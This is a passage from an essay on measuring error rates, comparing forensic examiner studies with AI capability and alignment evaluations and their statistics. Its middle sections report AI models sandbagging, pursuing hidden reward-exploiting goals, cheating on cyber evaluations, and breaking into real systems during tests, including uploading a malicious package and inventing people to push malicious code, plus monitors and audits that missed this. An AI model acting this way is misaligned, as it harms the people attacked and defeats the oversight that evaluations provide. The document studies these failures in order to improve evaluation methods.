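A panel's consensus can be wrong, however. Monson and colleagues cite a palm print study in which 45 identifications contradicted a consensus that the prints came from different people. The consensus was wrong in 36 of the 45 cases.

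### Reporting every outcome

Swofford, Lund and colleagues (2024), in *Inconclusive decisions and error rates in forensic science*, all from NIST, argue that the dispute arises from trying to squeeze six numbers into two. There are two possible truths and three possible answers, and they want studies to report how often each answer occurred under each truth. They illustrate the problem with two invented methods:

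| | True source | Identification | Inconclusive | Exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Method A** | Same | 89% | 10% | 1% |
| | Different | 1% | 40% | 59% |
| **Method B** | Same | 59% | 40% | 1% |
| | Different | 1% | 10% | 89% |

Both methods have false positive and false negative rates of 1 percent. But an inconclusive result from Method A is four times as likely when the items come from different sources, so it is evidence in the suspect's favor. An inconclusive result from Method B is four times as likely when the items come from the same source, so it is evidence against the suspect.

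Real inconclusive results often resemble those of Method A. Guyll and colleagues had 228 examiners make 1,811 comparisons of cartridge cases. The examiners made only five false identifications and one false elimination, but they reached inconclusive results on 36 percent of the different-source pairs and 6.5 percent of the same-source pairs. If half of all comparisons were same-source, different-source pairs would account for 76 percent of the inconclusive results for one pistol model and 98 percent for the other. Guyll and colleagues conclude that prosecutors should disclose inconclusive results to the defense because they may help a defendant.

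The pattern probably reflects laboratory practice more than the marks themselves. Many firearms examiners hesitate to eliminate a gun because wear, dirt or different ammunition can make the same gun leave dissimilar marks. In the FBI and Ames study, 7 percent of examiners worked under policies that forbade eliminations based on fine marks alone.

Swofford and colleagues also distinguish a method's accuracy from whether an examiner followed it. If a laboratory's procedure sets how much agreement justifies an identification, an examiner who finds that much and still reports "inconclusive" has not followed it. Checking for this would address the suspicion that examiners avoid hard cases, but only where the procedure contains such a rule. The FBI requires more agreement than an examiner would expect between two different people's prints, which gives a reviewer little to check.

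Reporting the whole table is the best of these proposals, because readers can use it to calculate whichever of the competing error rates they prefer, but can't reconstruct the table from a single rate.

### Volunteers and missing answers

Most participants in these studies volunteered, and people who volunteer for a test may be better at it than those who don't. Khan and Carriquiry believed that participants in the FBI and Ames study had to belong to the examiners' professional association and work for a public employer. Of the 60 firearms experts they looked up in a legal database, only 38 percent met both conditions. Monson and colleagues, however, report that they did not require membership, and 18 of the 157 participants who answered a question about accreditation worked in unaccredited laboratories. The study was therefore less selective than Khan and Carriquiry thought, although it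 excluded examiners outside the United States.

Monson and colleagues reply that nobody has shown volunteers to be more accurate than other examiners. Ulery and colleagues point out that no list of all American fingerprint examiners exists, so researchers can't draw a random sample. Khan and Carriquiry agree that this is a problem but suggest that researchers could at least invite a random selection of people from professional membership lists.

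Missing answers may matter more. About a third of the examiners who signed up for the 2011 fingerprint study do not appear in its results. At least 32 percent of those who showed interest in the FBI and Ames study dropped out before answering anything, and Khan and Carriquiry estimate that the rest left about 35 percent of their bullet comparisons undone across all stages of the study. Missing answers would do little harm if examiners simply ran out of time, but they would make the published error rate too low if examiners tended to skip the comparisons they would have got wrong.

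Khan and Carriquiry found some evidence for the second possibility in the palm-print study. Examiners employed outside the United States made half of the study's false positives. These examiners were 19 percent of those in the analysis but 29 percent of those who left more than half of their comparisons blank. Khan and Carriquiry then simulated a study like the FBI's, in which examiners skipped 87 percent of the comparisons they would have got wrong. Researchers running that study would have observed a false positive rate of 0.7 percent when the true rate was 3.6 percent.

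The simulation shows what could happen, and Khan and Carriquiry acknowledge that it does not fit the data the FBI later released, in which every false positive came from an examiner who had answered every comparison. Monson and colleagues compared participants who withdrew early with those who stayed and found no significant difference in accuracy. This is only partly reassuring, because the error counts they give for the two groups do not add up to the study's totals, and because the result can't show how anyone would have answered the comparisons left undone. Researchers could reduce the uncertainty by publishing the full list of comparisons they assigned to each examiner, including the unanswered ones.

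The 2025 fingerprint study left less room for such selection. To and Cuellar (2026) report that, in *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025*, participants could not skip or reorder comparisons, so an examiner who wanted to avoid a difficult pair had to stop altogether. Some examiners did not finish, and about 9 percent of the assigned responses are missing.

### Thousands of answers from a few people

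The 17,121 responses in the 2011 study came from only 169 examiners looking at 744 pairs of prints. Several errors may therefore come from the same careless examiner or the same misleading pair. Standard formulas for confidence intervals treat each response as independent, which makes the intervals too narrow. Ulery and colleagues knew this but used the standard method. When Hendricks and Neumann reanalyzed the data with a method that accounts for the dependence between responses, they got similar error rates but much wider intervals.

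Monson and colleagues let the error rate vary between examiners. Their 95 percent interval for the false positive rate on bullets is 0.3 to 1.4 percent, compared with 0.4 to 1.1 percent under the standard method.

The average false-identification rate of 0.7 percent also describes few of the examiners. Ten of the 173 made all 20 false identifications of bullets, and one of those ten wrongly identified 4 of 18 different-source pairs. A judge can learn from the study that most examiners do better than the average and a few do far worse, but not which kind a particular witness is. Examiners made an average of about 16 different-source bullet comparisons each, far too few to measure an individual's error rate.

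### Tests that examiners don't recognize

Participants in all these studies knew they were taking part in research. Ulery and colleagues wrote that examiners would ideally not know, but thought this impractical for laboratories that handle physical evidence. Monson and colleagues added that research rules require informed consent and that test items might get mixed up with real evidence.

Examiners who know they are being tested could be more careful than usual. Monson and colleagues argue that other differences offset this, because participants had no second examiner to check their work, as they would in a real case, and might have taken less trouble when nobody's freedom was at stake. That is plausible, but there is no evidence that the effects cancel out. Examiners might also be either more or less willing to answer "inconclusive" in a study than in real cases. *Shifting decision thresholds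 can undermine the probative value and legal utility of forensic pattern-matching evidence* notes that researchers know little about where examiners set their thresholds in real cases.

The Houston Forensic Science Center examines evidence for the city's police. Its quality-control staff submit mock evidence with known answers as ordinary casework, so examiners don't know when they are being tested. A summary of the results for 373 latent prints by CSAFE (2025), a forensic statistics center at Iowa State University, reports that examiners made no false identifications, though they made other errors. It also reports that prints rated "good" were more than twice as likely to lead to a correct conclusion as those rated "ugly".

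The Houston tests also included searching the fingerprint database, a step that black-box studies leave out. The true source appeared among the top ten candidates only 41.7 percent of the time, compared with the 53.4 percent expected from the quality of the prints. An examiner can't identify someone the software never lists, and a study in which examiners receive ready-made pairs would miss this failure.

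Blind tests are more realistic than black-box studies but smaller. If Houston's examiners made false identifications at the rate found in 2011, about one in 700 comparisons, they could easily examine 373 prints without making one. That they made none is therefore consistent with the black-box results but does not show that the laboratory does better.

### The neglected error

Researchers have studied exclusions, the forensic counterpart of rule-out claims about AI models, less than identifications. *The Overlooked Risks of Non-Validated Exclusions* (Cuellar, 2024) traces this imbalance to the legal principle that it is better to let ten guilty people escape than to make one innocent person suffer. Many studies report only false positives, so an examiner who excluded everyone would have a reported error rate of zero.

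Cuellar argues that a wrong exclusion can also convict an innocent person. In an example loosely based on a real case, the police suspect two brothers and have a hair without a root. Brothers share the kind of DNA that can be extracted from it, so an examiner compares the hair under a microscope. He excludes Brother B but declines to say that the hair came from Brother A. The prosecutor tells the jury that it must have been A. The exclusion has the same effect as an identification, yet nobody has measured how often such exclusions are wrong. In 2018 the professional board for forensic dentists adopted guidelines that let its members exclude a suspect as the source of a bite mark but not identify one. Cuellar objects that dentists can't even reliably agree whether an injury is a bite mark.

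Her criticism applies less well to fingerprints, where researchers have measured false exclusions and found them common. In the palm-print study, examiners wrongly excluded the true source in 9.5 percent of cases, while the false positive rate was 0.7 percent. The *Interpol review of fingermarks and other body impressions 2019–2022* concludes that examiners set their thresholds to prevent false identifications, which leads to more false exclusions. Examiners may not realize how many false exclusions they make, since 65 percent of those in the 2011 study said they were unaware of having made any since their training.

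A second examiner who did not know the first one's answer would catch most false exclusions. Ulery and colleagues estimated that two examiners would both wrongly exclude the same person in only 0.85 percent of same-source comparisons, compared with 7.5 percent for one examiner. In the 2025 study, other examiners also repeated only 15 percent of the false exclusions. Yet many laboratories have a second examiner check identifications but not exclusions, partly because checking so many exclusions would be expensive.

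## How could the error rate of an AI evaluation be measured, and by whom?

Researchers can measure firearms examiners' error rates because they fired the test bullets themselves and know which gun each one came from. To measure AI evaluators' error rates the same way, researchers would have to prepare models whose abilities they already know and count how often evaluators misjudge them.

### A black-box study of AI evaluators

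Suppose a government institute prepares 40 models. It gives 20 a skill, such as breaking into computers, and trains those 20 to fail at the task unless the prompt contains a password. The other 20 lack the skill. The institute sends all 40 to several evaluation teams without telling them how many have it. Each team spends as much time and money as it normally would, then reports each model as "skilled", "unskilled" or "cannot tell". A team's false negative rate is the share of the 20 skilled models that it reports as unskilled. Its false positive rate is the share of the other 20 that it reports as skilled. The institute publishes every answer, including "cannot tell", and lists any models a team did not finish testing.

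Anyone can confirm that the skilled models have the skill by typing the password and watching them succeed. Guaranteeing that the other models lack the skill is harder. The institute could remove everything that teaches it from the training data, but AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, reported in October 2026 that such filtering may not hold up in biological models if someone trains them further. So "absent" would have to mean that a stated amount of extra training did not bring the skill back.

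Testing a team on only forty models would also leave its error rate quite uncertain. If the team caught all 20 hidden skills, the upper 95 percent bound on its miss rate, computed as PCAST did for fingerprints, would still be 14 percent. To get the bound below 5 percent, the team would need to catch 59 out of 59. Apollo Research, an evaluation organization, has written that a mature field should be able to state, for example, that a bad outcome is less likely than 1 in 10,000 in normal use. Evaluators could conceivably run the roughly 30,000 trials needed to support that claim on a single model, but nobody will build thousands of models to test the evaluators. Adding teams helps less than adding models, since every team may miss skills hidden by the same good method.

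The planted skills are also artificial. In a real evaluation, a team may choose poor prompts and miss a skill that nobody has hidden, and such skills might be easier or harder to find than password-protected ones. A bad result would therefore be more informative than a good one. If a team overlooked planted skills, a regulator would have reason to doubt its rule-out claims. Finding them all would show only that the team can defeat one kind of concealment. Neither result would test the later inferences, from skill to uplift and from uplift to risk.

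### What blind audits have found

Researchers have run small versions of this study, which they call auditing games. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model with the hidden goal of exploiting known flaws in the automated scoring used to train it. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the goal, and three found it. The fourth could only send prompts and read the replies, without access to the training data or the model's internal workings. The game included no model without a hidden goal, so it could not measure how often teams would raise a false alarm about such a model.

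In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a red team trained two models to sandbag, or perform below their ability, and also prepared three innocent models meant to look suspicious. One innocent model overused double negatives, and another sometimes switched into Greek, Chinese or Arabic while reasoning. A blue team of three or four people had to pick out the sandbaggers. It first spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and checking the models' internal activity for signs of deception. It then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, but wasn't told how it had done so far. The table shows the blue team's estimate of the probability that each model was sandbagging.

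| Model | Truth | Without training access | With training access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Innocent | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Innocent | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Innocent | 95% | 95% |

At first the blue team was right only about Oak, and it wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". Training access let it catch Cedar and rightly drop its suspicion of Maple, but it also wrongly dropped its suspicion of Oak. Taylor and colleagues call both results worse than chance. Both scores were below the average expected from guessing, but someone tossing a coin for each model would get one or none right about 19 percent of the time. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that ten models (including five from a practice round) and a single blue team are too few to yield error rates.

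The dispute over inconclusive results also applies here. The final answer was 49 percent for both Maple and Oak, which counted as correct for Maple and as a mistake for Oak. A fingerprint examiner would probably have called both inconclusive, and excluding them changes the score from two right out of five to one out of three.

Oak also shows that a study that counts only final answers can miss errors in the reasoning behind them. Oak sandbagged on only one test, a set of hacking exercises. The blue team's first-round verdict was correct, but partly for the wrong reason, because the team was more confident that Oak was sandbagging on a reasoning test where it performed normally (92 percent) than on the hacking exercises (75 percent).

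Training on one correct worked example from a test restored both sandbaggers' full ability on that test. The blue team missed Oak because it ran out of time to try this on the hacking exercises. Training also raised some innocent models' scores, so a higher score after training does not prove that a model was hiding ability. That may not matter much in a dangerous-capability evaluation, where the evaluator mainly needs to know what the model can do after training. However, Taylor and colleagues warn that password-protected skills may be easier to bring out than skills a model hides for reasons of its own.

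National AI institutes have compared methods by testing models together. AISI and its American counterpart jointly tested OpenAI's o1 before its release in 2024, and in July 2025 AISI reported on an international exercise in which institutes tested AI agents for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cybersecurity threats. Without known answers, such exercises can measure agreement but not accuracy. Disagreement still sets a minimum on the error rate. If two institutes give opposite answers about 20 percent of models, one of them is wrong each time, so their average error rate is at least 10 percent. The true rate could be much higher, because institutes can also agree and be wrong, as four examiners were when they matched a fingerprint to Brandon Mayfield.

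### Mistakes by automated graders

Evaluators can't read every answer, so they often have a second language model do the grading. Its error rate is easier to measure than a whole evaluation team's, because people can grade a random sample of the same answers. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng et al., 2023) compared GPT-4 with human experts at choosing the better of two chatbot answers. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 agreed with the humans 85 percent of the time, while the humans agreed with each other 81 percent. That is encouraging for everyday questions, but it doesn't show that an automated grader can tell a laboratory protocol that would work from one that only sounds plausible.

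Once evaluators know a grader's error rates, they can correct for them. Suppose it fails 10 percent of right answers and passes 5 percent of wrong ones. If a model gets a share *t* of the questions right, the grader will pass 0.90*t* + 0.05(1 − *t*) of its answers. Solving for *t* gives:

*t* = (share passed − 0.05) ÷ 0.85

Grader errors can mean that a reported score of 60 percent corresponds to a true score of about 65 percent, and a reported 6 percent to about 1 percent. The same grader can therefore understate a strong model's ability and make a model that can do almost nothing appear to succeed occasionally. AISI has published a statistical framework that estimates a grader's reliability and answers the evaluation's main question at the same time.

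The correction works only if the grader makes mistakes at the same rate on the new model as on the sample, and cheating can make those rates differ. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. In a typical exercise, the model must break into a system and retrieve a secret piece of text, known as the flag. A grader that checks only for the right flag will pass a model that found a shortcut, even though the model may lack the skill being tested.

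### Incidents as unplanned checks

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests, and it later found a fourth. An outside partner had built the tests and told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the main public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used passwords leaked from one of them to get into a security company's database.

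Anthropic audits its models before release for misalignment, a tendency to act in ways the developer did not intend. It wrote that these audits had given no warning of misalignment this severe. The audits had never included a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and could not be solved using only the permitted targets. This was a false negative about what the models would do, not about what they can do.

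AISI also had an incident that month, although it had turned on internet access deliberately. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organizations. Across all the models tested, eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports 19 unauthorized actions in 10 of 122 runs, and 17 of the actions involved Mythos 5. One agent submitted malicious code to a real software project and invented people to argue for it. The project's maintainer rejected the code, and investigators found no harm.

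Incidents are a poor substitute for a planned study, because they can reveal only misses. If an audit flags a model that would have behaved well, no incident follows. Even a miss comes to light only if someone notices the incident. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how its security team spotted unusual data leaving the institute's systems. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but overlooked a group of tests that also had internet access, which included the fourth incident. The company then scanned 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant. The scan found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Finding the four known cases was a small known-answer test of the search, but an easy one, because its designers already knew what those cases looked like.

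Incidents can also provide ground truth for testing the tools meant to catch them. When Anthropic tested its monitoring tools on the three incidents it had studied in depth, the classifiers that block dangerous actions in its coding product would have stopped two. Another monitor, which reads the model's written reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor treated this as true. The FBI's second and third fingerprint examiners made much the same mistake by starting from someone else's conclusion.

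### Models that recognize a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models do this. They assembled 746 records of conversations and longer agent sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model questions about the records, such as whether the exchange seemed to have arisen naturally. Each model's score, called AUROC, is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition would score 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older ones.

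These scores depend on how researchers ask. Using the same questions for every model, as earlier work had done, lowered some scores by up to 0.08. The scores also depend on the source of the real-use records. All the judging models rated sessions produced by Claude as more realistic than those produced by other companies' models, mainly because of their style. A model can therefore appear to recognize tests when it has partly recognized a rival model's writing style.

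A model that can spot a test when asked may not notice one unasked, or may notice and behave no differently. Anthropic has examined its models' internal activity during audits for signs that awareness of being tested affects their behavior. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the results from a recent system card. In 43 percent of its audit transcripts, Claude Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test and let this influence a substantive choice, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. cheema rightly complains that the system card includes little estimate of how much awareness changed the model's behavior, or in which direction, so a reader can't tell from the 43 percent alone whether to think better or worse of the model. Researchers can estimate the effect by suppressing the internal signals linked to awareness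 and seeing whether behavior changes, as several groups cited by Li and colleagues have done.

Awareness of being tested is a milder problem with forensic examiners, because they have little reason to fail on purpose. According to Li and colleagues, it can distort AI results in either direction. A model might behave well because it is being watched, or badly because nothing seems to be at stake. On a test of ability, it might underperform on purpose or cheat.

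Houston's crime laboratory hides test samples in ordinary casework. AISI is trying something similar with a tool that imitates the working environment of a coding agent inside an AI company. But a test environment is harder to disguise than a fingerprint card. In April 2026, AISI reported that an agent in one of its sealed test environments had identified the institute by name, despite countermeasures. The agent had also inferred who one of the human operators was and pieced together a timeline of the institute's research.

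The July incident raised the question of how to interpret bad behavior by a model that calls its surroundings a simulation. In August, Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that AISI was unsure how far the agent had believed it was in a fictional scenario. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined this for AISI by rerunning the evaluation in simulated copies. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers showed similar but less pronounced behavior.

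Anthropic reached a compatible conclusion by replaying its Mythos 5 incident with altered evidence. When the evidence made it clearer that the surroundings were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In July Anthropic had written that the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. It later conceded that it should not have relied on the models' own statements about their beliefs.

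Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behavior in a test as important evidence of misalignment even when the model has called the test a simulation. That seems right, because a model that uses bad reasoning to conclude it is in a simulation could do the same in real use. Good behavior is weaker evidence of alignment, since the model may have behaved well only because it recognized the test.

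Rates are harder to interpret than single acts. In Anthropic's simulated version of its incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models about 30 percent. But the newer models did so only after stating, this time correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so nobody knows how often they would do it if they thought the targets were real. Comparing models within one simulation is somewhat safer. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that, before its release, this OpenAI model attacked forbidden targets more often than two of its predecessors. Even that comparison could mislead if the models differ in how readily they recognize the simulation.

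### Testers who know the wanted answer

The people running a test can also be swayed by what they know. *Contextual Information Renders Experts Vulnerable to Making Erroneous Identifications* (Itiel Dror, David Charlton and Ailsa Péron, 2006) tested five experienced fingerprint examiners, each on a pair of prints from their own past cases that they had declared a match about five years earlier. A colleague now presented the pair as the one the FBI had wrongly matched in the Mayfield case. Only one examiner declared a match again, three said the prints did not match, and one could not decide. The experiment shows that context can change an expert's answer, but with five people and no comparison group, it cannot show how often this happens.

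Dror and Greg Hampikian found a similar pattern in *Subjectivity and Bias in Forensic DNA Mixture Interpretation* (2011). In a gang-rape case, analysts knew that one suspect had accused another, and they concluded that the accused man's DNA could be in the mixture. Dror and Hampikian gave the same data to 17 analysts who knew nothing about the case. One agreed, 12 excluded the man and four found the data inconclusive. The 17 worked in a different laboratory, so differences in training may explain part of the disagreement.

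Glenn Langenburg and colleagues, in *Testing for Potential Contextual Bias Effects During the Verification Stage of the ACE-V Methodology* (2009), found that fingerprint experts given biasing information reached fewer definite conclusions and made fewer errors than experts given none. Context therefore does not always push experts toward the suggested answer. Novices given the same information tended to make mistakes, especially when it pointed to the wrong answer.

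Anthropic ran essentially the same experiment on a model. It showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of computer output that the model had received during the incident, without the history. The copies were much more likely to take the output as a sign that the system was real than Mythos 5 had been during its attack.

The usual remedy in forensic science is to reveal information in stages. In 2008 Dan Krane and colleagues proposed sequential unmasking, in which a DNA analyst interprets the crime-scene sample and records the result before seeing the suspect's profile. Later versions let the analyst revise the first reading afterward but require a record of the change. This approach might have prevented some of the errors in the Mayfield case. It needs a second person who knows the whole case and decides what to release and when, which small laboratories may find hard to arrange.

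AI evaluators could adopt much of this with little extra work. Before testing begins, they could write down what score would count as dangerous, and they could have graders mark answers without knowing which model produced them. Active Site took similar precautions in its laboratory trial.

Complete blinding would backfire, however, because evaluators who know little about a model will test it badly. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that deeper access, more information and more time would reduce both false negatives and false positives. The auditing games offer some support. In Marks's game, the only team that failed had the least access, and Taylor's blue team improved slightly once it could train the models. A sensible compromise would be to give evaluators the technical details at the start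 but withhold the developer's conclusion until they have recorded their own.

A developer can't easily measure the error rate of its own evaluation. Its staff know which result would let the company release the model on schedule, and they may own shares in the company. They have much more at stake than a fingerprint examiner who hears that a suspect has confessed. Outsiders could help by keeping the test questions from the developer or by doing the testing themselves.

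### Hidden test data and outside assessors

In July 2026 NIST, the US standards agency, launched a program that tests models on data their developers have never seen. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* explains that this keeps test questions out of a model's training data, where they would inflate its score. Researchers can contribute data sets, and developers can volunteer their models. The program starts with models that process images and text in quantum science, genomics and public-safety video, so it does not yet measure dangerous capabilities. NIST cautions that results from so few tasks may not predict performance elsewhere.

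Hidden data solves only the problem of leaked answers. A model may recognize that it is being tested, and whoever interprets the score may know whose model it is. Outsiders also have to trust NIST about questions they cannot inspect. But a body that can keep test questions secret could also keep the answer key for a black-box study of evaluators.

Outside testing depends heavily on what the developer allows. Charnock and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. At the lowest, evaluators can only query the model and receive minimal information about it. At the middle level, they can see some of its internal workings and receive substantial information. At the highest, they have full access and can even retrain the model. Time also limits testing. AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. A developer can also exclude a particular tester.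 After the July incident, Anthropic paused some external cybersecurity evaluations and, eWeek reports, kept Mythos 5.1 out of AISI's pre-release testing. If developers can choose their testers for each model, the published results may have the same kind of selection bias as forensic studies that rely on volunteers.

Developers sometimes give outsiders much more access. Anthropic signed an agreement to have METR, a nonprofit evaluator, investigate its four incidents independently. Anthropic gave METR access to transcripts, including some from outside the period of the incidents, and to employees, whom it allowed to share confidential information. The first agreement covered eight weeks, with an option to extend, and Anthropic wrote that it intended to give METR as much time as METR thought necessary.

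METR has this access only because Anthropic agreed to it. Assessors who work so closely with a company can learn far more than a team given a week of chat access, but they may also come to share the company's assumptions, which is a reason to have them record their own findings before hearing the company's. Charnock and colleagues list nondisclosure agreements among the safeguards a developer can use to protect its secrets. Such an agreement need not weaken a report if it only keeps technical secrets out, but if it stops the assessors from disclosing how they tested the model, or which tests the company declined to let them run, readers can't judge a finding that the model is safe.

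## How wide should the margin of error on a score be?

Even an independent assessor with full access to a model would get a different score if she reran the test or wrote new questions. The questions she picked might be unusually hard or easy. The model might answer the same question differently on another run, because language models generate text partly at random. The grader might mark a good answer wrong. A different set-up, such as another prompt or better tools, might also raise the score.

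Evaluators usually summarize this variation with a standard error, which is roughly how far a score typically is from the true value. A 95 percent confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. The size of the standard error depends on which true value the evaluators are trying to measure.

### Accuracy on the test and beyond it

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) distinguishes between benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the exact questions in a test. Generalized accuracy is how well it would do on all the similar questions that could have been in the test.

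Benchmark accuracy is enough when only the questions in the benchmark matter. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of a driving test whose questions everyone can read in advance. A regulator assessing a model's knowledge of virology usually needs generalized accuracy, because an attacker will run into problems that aren't in the test.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows how to split the variance of a score into two parts, and a standard error for each kind of accuracy follows from that. Suppose a test has *n* questions and the model answers each one *K* times. Let *B* be the variance between questions, which is large if the model finds some much easier than others. Let *W* be the average variance within a question, which is large if the model's answers to the same question keep changing between right and wrong. Then:

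Standard error of benchmark accuracy = √(*W* ÷ *nK*)

Standard error of generalized accuracy = √((*B* + *W* ÷ *K*) ÷ *n*)

Benchmark accuracy leaves out *B* because its questions are fixed. Miller works through a case in which the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent across the questions, so that *B* is 1/12 and *W* is 1/6. For a test of 100 questions, the formulas give these standard errors, in percentage points:

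| Runs per question | Benchmark accuracy | Generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.1 | 5.0 |
| 6 | 1.7 | 3.3 |
| 100 | 0.4 | 2.9 |

Repeating the same questions can bring the error in benchmark accuracy as close to zero as the evaluators like, but the error in generalized accuracy will stay near 2.9 points until they write more questions.

Miller advises against removing the randomness by turning down the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choices are. In one of his examples, *W* falls to zero but *B* triples to 1/4, because the model now always gets right a question it used to get right 60 percent of the time. The total for a single run stays the same, and evaluators can no longer reduce it by averaging several runs.

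### What NIST found with 22 models

Keller and colleagues tested 22 leading models on GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge in many languages). Evaluators often calculate a standard error by dividing the standard deviation of the question scores by √*n*. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the study, this method gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy but needlessly wide ones for benchmark accuracy. In Miller's case, it would give 5.0 points for a single run, but the correct figure for benchmark accuracy is 4.1.

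Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. In an example from Wang, two models answer the same 100 true-or-false questions, and each always gives the same answers. One gets 50 right and the other 52. The second model is certainly better at those 100 questions, since rerunning the test won't change the result. But its score on a different 100 questions could easily be 5 points higher or lower, so a two-point lead is hardly any evidence that it is better in general.

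Keller and colleagues also estimated generalized accuracy with a generalized linear mixed model, a method that is well established in other fields but that few AI evaluators use. It analyzes all the answers together and estimates an ability for each AI model and a difficulty for each question. In a simple version:

log(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = ability of the AI model − difficulty of the question

Here *p* is the chance of a correct answer, which is 50 percent when ability and difficulty are equal. The method treats the difficulties as random draws from a bell curve and estimates its width from the data. In the NIST study, the method produced scores similar to the plain averages but with narrower intervals.

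The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions. Question difficulties must roughly follow a bell curve, and in the simple version, a question that is hard for one AI model must also be hard for the others. The second assumption would fail if one developer had removed virology from its model's training data, because that model would then miss questions that other models answer easily. Evaluators can check some of these assumptions against the data, and should do so before relying on the narrower interval to clear a model.

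The method can also help evaluators decide how to spend their budget. Some of the models averaged about 83 percent on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about small tables of data and the other about whether arguments are logically valid. On the table task, their answers to the same question varied less from run to run than on the argument task, but their performance varied more from question to question. An evaluator who wanted a more precise score would therefore gain more from writing new questions for the table task and from rerunning the existing questions for the argument task.

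### A score of 83 out of 100

If a model answers each question once and each answer is marked pass or fail, the usual standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*), where *p* is now the share it got right. For 83 right answers out of 100, this is 3.8 points, which gives an interval from 76 to 90 percent. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from Canada's industry ministry (ISED), gives 74 to 89 percent for the same score. Those figures match the Wilson interval, a slightly better method that includes every true score for which a result of 83 would be unsurprising. The two methods give similar intervals here, but the intervals differ more as a score approaches 0 or 100.

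ISED then compares this model with one that scored 87, whose Wilson interval runs from 79 to 92 percent. Because the two models' intervals overlap, ISED warns that there may be no statistical reason to think the second model is better. But overlap is only a rough guide. If both models answered the same questions, neither could have scored higher because its test was easier, so evaluators should compare their results question by question.

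Wang shows how much this helps on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. When two models each solve about half the problems, their overall scores must differ by 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant. Comparing their answers problem by problem and averaging over many runs lowers that threshold to between 2 and 4 points. This analysis has more statistical power, meaning it is more likely to detect a real difference. Miller recommends calculating the power before running a test, to find out whether the test could answer the question.

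### No successes in 20 attempts

Statistical power matters most when a developer wants to show that a model can't do something. Suppose a model tries 20 times to break into a test network and fails every time. The usual formula gives a standard error of zero, as if 20 failures proved that the model can't break in. That formula relies on the central limit theorem, which describes how averages behave in large samples. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against relying on the theorem with fewer than a few hundred data points.

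An exact bound is easy to calculate. If the model's true success rate is *p*, its chance of failing *n* times in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper 95 percent bound is the success rate at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

Upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Attempts, all failed | Upper 95% bound | Chance of this result if the true rate is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 60% |
| 20 | 14% | 36% |
| 50 | 6% | 8% |
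| 100 | 3% | 0.6% |
| 300 | 1% | almost zero |

A model that succeeds once in 20 attempts on average would pass a 20-attempt test more than a third of the time. Evaluators also need to state which kind of bound they use. The table gives one-sided bounds, which suit a claim that a rate is below some limit. An ordinary two-sided 95 percent interval for 20 failures in 20 attempts would have an upper end of 17 percent.

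These bounds are more worrying if an attacker can keep trying. A model with a true success rate of 14 percent would have a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once in another 20 attempts. To show that an attacker with 20 attempts had less than a 5 percent chance of success, evaluators would need to see 1,169 failures in a row. For a hacking task that takes a model several hours, that many attempts could be too expensive. The developer should then report the bound its tests support and not claim that the model lacks the capability.

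### Questions that come in groups

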